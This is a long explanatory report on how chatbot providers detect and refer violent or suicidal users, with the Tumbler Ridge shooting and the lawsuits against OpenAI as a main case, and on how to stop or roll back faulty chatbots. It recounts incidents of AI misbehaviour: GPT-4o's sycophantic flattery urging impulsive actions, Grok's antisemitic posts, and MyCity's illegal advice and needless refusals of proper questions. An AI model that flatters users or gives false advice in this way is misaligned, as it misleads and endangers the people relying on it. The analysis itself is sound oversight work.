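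The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case to investigators, who assess the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI's post doesn't list those criteria. It also gives no time limit for the review, so it is unclear how long an urgent case might wait.

If a user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes milder measures that the company announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

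Ending a chat stops the user from getting anything more out of it, but it also ends any attempt to calm him down. Anthropic was more cautious about ending chats. When it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. There seems to be no published evidence on whether ending or continuing such chats leads to less violence.

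### Risk to self and risk to others

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's 2025 policy was to direct users who wanted to hurt themselves towards support, and to send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police. In the August 2025 post that described this policy, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

A suicidal user can accept or refuse help, and she may stop talking if she expects the police to come. The possible victim of an attack isn't part of the conversation and may not know about the threat. But the two risks can overlap, as when someone plans to kill his family and then himself, so a reviewer who finds signs that a user is suicidal should keep looking for threats to others.

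| Step | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Signs of violence towards others |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | Offers support and crisis services | Refuses practical help; may end the chat |
| Human review | Reviewers check possible acute distress before OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents | Reviewers assess flagged conversations |
| Account | No routine ban described | OpenAI may pause or ban it |
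| Family or friends | OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents or an adult's chosen contact | OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents if it deactivates the account |
| Police | No referrals as of August 2025 | OpenAI refers imminent and credible risks |

The number of users helps explain why software handles most of the suicide cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 100,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,500 people.

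Parents can receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their teenager's. If the software and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, which ConnectSafely notes can include suicidal thoughts, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or app. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert gives them only the information they need to keep their child safe. An alert could save a life, but it could make things worse if the teenager is in distress because of a parent.

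In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts and OpenAI couldn't reach the parents, it would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It is still working on alerts for paused accounts, according to Constantin.

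These protections depend on knowing who is a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age through an outside company. Correctly identifying a teenager still doesn't give OpenAI a way to contact a parent.

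OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who could receive a notification when the user might need support. This seems like the least intrusive way to involve another person, because the user chooses the contact in advance, presumably while well. It won't help people who have nobody to name, and they may be at particular risk.

In December 2025, Anthropic described its own, simpler process for handling suicide risk. When a classifier detects signs of risk in a conversation on Claude's app, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic required the app's users to be adults, so it had less need for parental alerts. The banner reaches the user quickly and protects her privacy, but if she ignores it, nobody else knows to check on her.

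A retailer can't run an investigations team, but someone may still tell its refund chatbot that she can't go on. The chatbot should immediately show her a crisis line and alert a worker. The worker needs a short written procedure for when to call emergency services and shouldn't have to judge the danger alone.

### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 11 to 13 at her former school before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

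In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged that an automatic system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but, on the evidence it had then, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), an Associated Press report, also notes that OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police.

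The user had a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Altman later apologised to the town for not reporting the first account, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

The ban therefore protected nobody in Tumbler Ridge. It didn't warn anyone who could have checked on the user, and she could still talk to ChatGPT. In its April post, OpenAI says that it discloses most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, only to the user. A ban is a reasonable penalty for misuse but a poor response to someone who may intend to kill people.

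A threat had to be both credible and imminent to meet the threshold for a police referral. In ordinary language, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think that the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if it is likely to happen soon. The attack came eight months after the ban. A reviewer could have taken the threat seriously in June and still decided that it wasn't imminent. Any rule that requires imminence has this weakness, because someone who prepares slowly may be at least as dangerous as someone who acts on impulse.

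Outsiders can't check OpenAI's judgement without seeing the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### How the threshold changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria in the months before her letter. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

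In its April post, OpenAI promises to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It kept "imminent" and "credible" but replaced "planning" with "risk", which is easier to establish. A user who writes for weeks about hating his classmates and owning a gun may present a risk even if he has never described a plan. The new wording gives reviewers more discretion but makes it harder for users to predict what OpenAI will report.

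O'Leary's assurance is weaker evidence for the new rules than it appears, because she knew what the user had gone on to do. A better test would be to mix the June conversations with similar ones from people who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers referred the June account but also almost all the others, the new rules would do little to help them tell dangerous users from harmless ones.

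OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the risk level at which its software raises an alert. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that regulation could follow if the company didn't act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

### What the lawsuits allege

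Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. According to Bond, their main allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the June conversations to be a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision.

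One of the complaints makes this claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but may not be able to prove yet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him instead, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. The reply Bond quotes is about who made the decision and why, so it doesn't settle whether an investigator recommended calling the police.

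British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court on 21 September. It accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants damages for recovery costs, including a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

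The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's suit therefore may not independently confirm what the families allege. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

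The answer affects what should change as well as the damages. If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers applied too strict a threshold, and a looser one might have led to a referral. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, and a looser threshold wouldn't solve that problem. The remedy then would be to let trained investigators make the referral themselves, or at least to require any executive who overrules them to record the reasons.

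The plaintiffs could lose even if they prove their account. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, a commentary on the province's plans, lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) calls the legal theory new and the obstacles real. One difficulty is showing that a report in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

### What 200 referrals can't show

OpenAI wrote in its 30 October 2026 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". That is a little more than two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

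The post gives no figures that would let anyone test this claim. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI doesn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it made in earlier quarters. OpenAI also doesn't say how many conversations it reviewed to find these cases.

The published number of referrals doesn't show how many involved real threats. If the police looked into exactly 200 referrals, they might have found 150 real threats, which would be an impressive result, or only five, which would mean OpenAI had sent them to 195 people who posed no danger. The figure also leaves out dangerous users whom OpenAI missed or decided not to report, as in Tumbler Ridge. If the number doubles next quarter, the cause could be more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold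 for referral.

OpenAI's post links to two news reports as evidence that referrals help, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

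If those 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and isn't one of the 200. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the replies could matter a great deal because they might show, for example, whether the user was writing a story or whether the chatbot had steered him towards a violent subject. A provider that reports someone should send both sides of the conversation.

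OpenAI already publishes more about its child safety reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, whereas OpenAI decides for itself which threats of violence to report. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since software can often identify an illegal image by matching it to a known one but has no similar way to tell whether someone intends to carry out a threat.

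OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company hasn't committed to particular statistics. The most useful would be the number of cases its staff reviewed, the number they referred to police in each country, what the police concluded, and how many bans OpenAI reversed on appeal. OpenAI could also have outside experts reread a random sample of dismissed cases to estimate what its reviewers miss.

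### The case for earlier referral

The best argument for reporting sooner is that the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. But it sees only the conversation, while the police may know that the user owns a gun, has threatened a neighbour or has a history of violence. A message that looks ambiguous to a reviewer could alarm an officer who knows the family. If the reviewer waits until the conversation alone proves the danger, nobody can combine it with what the police know.

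An attack also does far more harm than a wrongful referral. Suppose a wrongful referral does one unit of harm, an attack does 1,000, and the police prevent half of the attacks that a provider reports. If *p* is the chance that a user will attack, a referral does more good than harm when 500*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 0.2%. On these invented figures, a reviewer should call the police even about some users who are more than 99% likely to be harmless.

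Another argument for taking the decision away from companies is their financial interest. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are the people who make money from them. He favours a legal duty to report violent threats. The Government of British Columbia said in a statement that it has asked Canada's federal government for standards that would apply to all AI companies, including clear thresholds for reporting. A common threshold would at least prevent a company from gaining users by promising to report less.

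### The case against

The calculation above holds only if a wrongful referral does little harm. At a threshold of 0.2%, the police would investigate about 500 harmless people for every real attacker among the borderline cases. Real threats are so rare that even a good detector mostly flags harmless people, so lowering the threshold quickly adds many more. These would include novelists, people venting about an ex-husband and students researching a massacre.

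Reporting a user to the police can itself be dangerous. Officers who expect an armed attacker may find a frightened person in a mental health crisis, and the encounter could end in injury or death. An innocent user could also spend weeks in jail. The risk is greater in countries where the police punish dissent, because an angry message about a politician could become evidence against the user. OpenAI should therefore consider who will receive a report as well as how serious the threat seems.

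Human review can intrude on users' privacy even when nothing worse happens, because a stranger may read what they told a chatbot about their marriages, their illnesses and their worst thoughts. O'Leary acknowledged the tension between protecting users' privacy and preventing violence. Tech Policy Press, writing about OpenAI's plans for teenagers, questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict. Some measures serve both. For example, a chatbot that persuades a user to call a crisis line makes him safer without reporting him to anyone.

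Users may also stop asking for help. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of harming their own children, which horrify them. A mother who has such thoughts might ask a chatbot whether she is dangerous. If she has read that chatbots report people to the police, she may tell nobody, and miss the chance to learn that the condition is treatable. There seems to be no good measure of how many users a referral policy deters in this way, and they won't appear in any company's statistics.

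Therapists face a similar conflict. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask questions before deciding, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text. OpenAI's criteria no longer require the user to have named a target, so the company can report users in cases where California's rule would not require a therapist to act.

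Neither side's arguments justify limiting providers to staying silent or calling armed police. A provider could refer non-urgent cases to officers who specialise in assessing threats, or to a mental health crisis team where one exists, and keep emergency calls for attacks that seem about to happen. In June 2025, such a referral might have brought the Tumbler Ridge user to someone's attention without a reviewer having to decide that an attack was imminent. However, referrals depend on local services that a small town may not have.

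### Companion chatbot laws

California's main law on chatbots and suicide, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. That definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. It excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, such as the retailer's refund chatbot.

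An operator can't let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include notifying users who express such thoughts and referring them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

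From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must measure with evidence-based methods. The reports can't include users' personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

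New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws require a referral but not a human reviewer. A company could comply by showing a hotline number to everyone its software flags, even if no employee reads the conversations. This protects privacy and works at any hour, but users have to call the hotline themselves. SB 243's crisis protocol doesn't cover threats against other people, so it would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about the account it banned in June 2025. The count of referrals will have the same weakness as OpenAI's figure of 200, because it will show how often a chatbot displayed a crisis line but not how many people called it.

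## Stopping or rolling back a chatbot

If an update makes the retailer's chatbot pay every refund twice, someone has to decide how much of the service to stop, since banning users won't fix a faulty chatbot. They need to stop enough to end the losses without taking a working service away from customers who only want to know where their parcel is.

### From one chat to the whole service

The table lists the options from narrowest to widest. The speeds are rough estimates for a retailer that has already built the necessary switches.

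| Option | Who needs authority | Speed | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one chat | Any human agent | Seconds | The same fault in other chats |
| Disable one action, such as refunds | Shift supervisor | Minutes | Wrong answers and promises |
| Block one topic | Shift supervisor | Minutes, plus time to test the block | Questions that the block doesn't recognise |
| Restore earlier instructions | Engineer on call | Minutes to an hour | Faults in the model or the company's records |
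| Restore an earlier model | Engineering manager, and the provider if it runs the model | Hours to a day | The earlier model's own faults |
| Send everyone to people | Support manager | Minutes | Long queues |
| Shut down the service | Most senior person on duty | Minutes | Unfinished payments and past mistakes |

To disable refunds, the retailer should make the payment system reject the chatbot's requests. The retailer should also change the chatbot's instructions, or the chatbot will keep promising refunds that customers won't receive.

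Some switches take longer than expected to take effect everywhere. During one outage, OpenAI turned off a faulty setting and its services began recovering immediately, at 1:01 p.m. One region received the change late, so they did not fully recover until 3:05 p.m.

Blocking a topic can make people suspicious. A chatbot the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026 contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including one about the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). An organisation that blocks a topic should tell users and explain why.

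Rolling back a deployed chatbot means restoring an earlier version of its instructions or model. The retailer should save the model version, instructions, policy documents and settings together, because old instructions may not work with a new model. A retailer that rents its model can restore an earlier one only if the provider still offers it.

More people should have the power to stop the chatbot than to restart it. If a chatbot issues 1,000 refunds a day, a false alarm that stops refunds for an hour delays about 42. If the chatbot is paying every $40 refund twice, waiting an hour to stop it costs about $1,700. A supervisor who suspects this should be free to stop refunds without asking a manager. Before anyone restarts them, an engineer should show that the fault is gone.

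### A safe state for the refund chatbot

The AI Act's stop-button rule mentions a "safe state". For the refund chatbot, this could mean that no new refund can start, every refund in progress has a known outcome, and customers know what has happened and where else to get help.

Suppose a supervisor stops the chatbot at 2:05 p.m., when 12 refunds are unfinished. The bank has already accepted five, so the retailer lets them go through and checks them afterwards. Four are still waiting for approval. The retailer cancels those requests and has a worker decide the claims from the beginning.

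For the last three refunds, the connection failed before the payment system could confirm whether it had paid. If a worker pays again, the customer with the cracked kettle may get $80, and if the worker doesn't, she may get nothing. Each refund should therefore have a unique reference number, so that staff can look up the payment and the payment system can reject a second one with the same number.

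Each customer should then see a fixed message rather than one written by the faulty model. It could read, "Our chatbot is unavailable. We haven't paid your $40 refund yet. A member of staff will email you by 5 p.m. tomorrow." The retailer can promise this only if someone will send the email. Its telephone line and email address also need to work without the chatbot. Cursor's chatbot answered the company's support email, so customers who wrote there for help reached the same chatbot that had made the error. If a customer had just told the refund chatbot that she couldn't go on, a worker should contact her before dealing with any refunds.

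Switching off a chatbot doesn't cancel promises already made to customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented. A business therefore has to find the customers who received wrong answers, including those who haven't complained.

### Finding customers and practising a shutdown

For each chat, the retailer should record the time, the customer's account, the full text, and any actions and payment references. It should also record which versions of the model, instructions and policy documents the chatbot used. If a wrong returns policy was live from 9 a.m. on Monday until noon on Wednesday, staff can list every chat that used it. If customers start 300 chats a day about return deadlines, staff would have roughly 640 to check.

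A search for "90 days" would miss a customer whom the chatbot told "about three months", so staff should also read a sample of the chats that the search left out. Customers who weren't logged in may have left no contact details, so the retailer can put a notice on its website for them. The retailer also needs to keep the logs long enough, because someone who wrongly believes she has 90 days may not try to return her kettle until day 80, well after a 30-day log has been deleted. Longer storage puts more private conversations at risk, so few people should have access to the old logs.

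A drill tests whether this works. The manager could create 50 test chats containing a false returns policy, report the fault to whoever is on duty, and time the response. The team has to find the right switch, stop refunds on the website and in the app, settle a few test payments, and list the customers to contact. If the list contains only 35 of the 50 test customers, the records or the search needs fixing.

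The manager should time each drill until the last channel has stopped, because a refund can still go out through the app after the website has stopped. It makes sense to practise first on a copy of the system and then on the live one at a quiet hour, since the change behind OpenAI's outage had passed its internal tests and failed only in live use. Some drills should take place when the usual manager is unreachable, to find out whether anyone else has the password and feels allowed to use it. There seems to be no published evidence on how much such drills help with chatbots, but a small one takes only a few hours of staff time.

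### Four incidents

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and xAI paused its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In 2026 Meta shut down an account recovery tool that had let attackers take over Instagram accounts. New York City left its MyCity chatbot for business owners online for almost two years after journalists reported that it gave illegal advice.

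The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

| Stage | GPT-4o | Grok | MyCity | Instagram tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
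| Start | Update released 24–25 April 2025 | Update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, 7 July 2025 | Launch in autumn 2023 | First breach 17 April 2026 |
| Detection | Clear to OpenAI by 27 April | Public outcry on 8 July | Press report on 29 March 2024 | Meta finds the breach on 31 May |
| Decision | Change the instructions, then restore the old model | Pause public replies | Keep it online | Disable the tool |
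| Action | New instructions late on 27 April; rollback from 28 April | Pause after 16 hours | Stronger warnings in 2024; offline by 4 February 2026 | Same-day shutdown |
| Repair | Tests for flattery before future launches | Removal of old code | No repaired version | Account locks; notices to users dated 19 June |

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company was trying to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow on 29 April.

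OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for replies that got a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, automatic tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users liked the new version. The company later called this the wrong decision.

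The user ratings were poor evidence against the testers' doubts, because people often like flattery, yet OpenAI treated the passed A/B test as a reason to worry less. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 40% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. If the fault is flattery, and faulty updates pass the A/B test 95% of the time and sound ones 90%, a pass raises the chance slightly further, to about 32%.

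These figures are invented, and the real decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If they felt uneasy before most launches, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem with this one. Still, OpenAI could have postponed the update for a few days, asked the testers for examples and built a test from them. Its staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy. The company has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

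The rollback restored a model that also had problems. By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). OpenAI was retiring the model by then.

### Grok's partial stop

After Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic stereotypes in public posts, xAI paused its public replies, but users could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Stopping the public account first was sensible because millions of people could see its posts. But xAI only established the cause later, so it probably could not have known at the time whether the private chats were safe.

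xAI's first statement, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, said that it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. Its investigation later found that an update to code outside the language model had brought back old instructions. These led Grok to draw on users' posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

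Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave other explanations, saying on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users. Maginative reported that on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix its political extremes through its instructions, but that the underlying model had absorbed too much "garbage". If he was right about the model, removing the old instructions may have stopped the worst posts without fixing the underlying tendency. A retailer could make a similar mistake by restoring its old instructions and assuming that the fault is gone, when the model or a policy document is also causing it.

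### Meta's same-day shutdown

Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram breach but disabled the tool the day it did. The attackers could still have used password reset links that the tool had already sent, so Meta cancelled those links and made everyone using a potentially affected account prove their identity before getting back in. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool. The shutdown was narrow, and Meta continued its wider AI plans, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

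Meta notified users 19 days after the discovery, and could have done so sooner. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta counted 37 affected people in the state and called this an upper limit, because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the password resets. Meta was right to include the doubtful cases, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than leaving someone unaware that a stranger may have read her messages.

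### Why MyCity stayed online

New York City's MyCity chatbot told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. On 2 April 2024, four days after the first report, Mayor Eric Adams said the city would fix the chatbot and keep it available. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes in its early days.

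The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). The next day it suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024).

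The city also seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would answer, but in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that, as a result, the chatbot sometimes refused proper questions about rubbish collection and business licences, saying that it knew only about city government, but might give a detailed answer when asked the same question again.

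City officials and auditors disagreed about how bad the chatbot was. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors calculated that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city divided the negative ratings by all answers and got about 2%, which treats users who left no rating as satisfied. The city also claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors counted every question in the city's own August data and found accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7%.

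Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested closing it to save money. By 4 February, 22 months after the first report, the city had taken it down and replaced it with a notice that the test had ended and a link to the city's main website. It was still offline in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

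New York had known about the fault since the first report, but the people with the authority to stop the chatbot had publicly committed themselves to it. An organisation can reduce this problem by deciding before launch which failures will lead it to restrict the chatbot. For example, it could stop the chatbot from answering legal questions as soon as staff confirm two answers that would lead someone to break the law. With such a rule, the city could have kept the chatbot for simpler questions and sent legal questions to official pages.

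### Reporting serious incidents

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
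- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The refund chatbot isn't high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even if the chatbot paid out a large sum by mistake. It could apply to the hiring chatbot. If an update made that chatbot mark down women, the provider would probably have to report a breach of fundamental rights. None of the four incidents above would clearly have qualified, because none of those chatbots was obviously a high-risk system.

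Shutting down a chatbot can contribute to a serious incident. According to Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance counts downtime, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. If a chatbot that sorts emergency calls went offline and someone died waiting for an ambulance, the provider might have to report the incident. Such a system needs people ready to take over before anyone switches it off.

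The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. This rule shouldn't stop the provider from making a dangerous chatbot safe, but an engineer should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before restoring an earlier version.

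Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the high-risk classification, and the main high-risk duties have been postponed, so it will probably have little effect on hiring chatbots before December 2027.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting duties, which could cover a model behind an ordinary chatbot. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. A provider could have to report a sycophantic update like GPT-4o's if it had reason to suspect that the update had contributed to a user's death.

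## Deciding how much to automate

A retailer that can stop a faulty chatbot within minutes can let it decide more cases, because each fault does less damage. To choose which cases still go to a person, the retailer can compare the cost of a worker with the cost of the chatbot's mistakes. This works only if the retailer counts the right losses and has enough staff to handle the cases the chatbot refers.

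### A rule for referring a case

Suppose the chatbot gets a certain type of case wrong with probability *p*, and a worker gets it wrong with probability *q*. An error costs *L* on average, and using a worker costs *h* more than using the chatbot. If the chatbot decides, errors cost an average of *p* × *L* per case. If the worker decides, the average cost is *q* × *L* + *h*. The retailer should therefore refer the case when

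(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *h*.

The left side is the average loss that the worker prevents, and the right side is what she costs. Solving for *p* shows that referring the case is worthwhile when the chatbot's error rate is above *q* + *h*/*L*.

Suppose workers get 2% of cases wrong and spend 12 minutes on each at $30 an hour, so *h* is $6. If an error costs $200, the threshold is 0.02 + 6/200 = 0.05, or 5%. If an error costs $20, the threshold is 32%. An error that costs $6 or less never justifies using a worker.

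Tools that save workers time lower *h*. L'Oréal advisers issuing a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The same 64% saving would reduce the retailer's *h* from $6 to $2.16, ignoring the price of the software.

| Cost of an error | Threshold if a worker costs $6 | Threshold if a worker costs $2.16 |
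|---|---|---|
| $20 | 32% | 12.8% |
| $40 | 17% | 7.4% |
| $200 | 5% | 3.1% |
| $900 | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Better AI can therefore be a reason to send more cases to people, if it helps the staff more than it improves the chatbot.

The retailer can estimate *p* and *q* by having experienced staff check samples of past decisions. It shouldn't take *p* from the chatbot's stated confidence, which is often too high. If the chatbot reports a 3% chance of error on a $200 case when the real chance is 10%, the retailer doesn't send the case to staff and loses $10 on average.

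The value of *q* should come from workers in their normal conditions. A worker who starts from the chatbot's proposal may repeat its errors because of automation bias. Suppose the chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases, each error loses $200, and a worker's review costs $6 per case. If she catches half of the errors and adds none of her own, she prevents an average loss of $10 per case. If she catches only a quarter, she prevents $5, which is less than her review costs.

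### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives a bad answer if the retailer counts only its own losses. When the chatbot wrongly refuses the $40 refund for the cracked kettle, the retailer keeps $40 that it owes the customer. The error looks like a profit in the retailer's accounts, so no error rate would justify using a worker. *L* has to count the customer's losses too, including the time she spends disputing the refusal.

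Delay can count for or against a referral. If a customer waits 20 minutes for a worker and values her time at $15 an hour, the referral costs her $5 on top of the retailer's $6. Including her time raises the referral threshold for a $200 error from 5% to 7.5%. But she also loses $5 if the chatbot repeats the same replies for 20 minutes.

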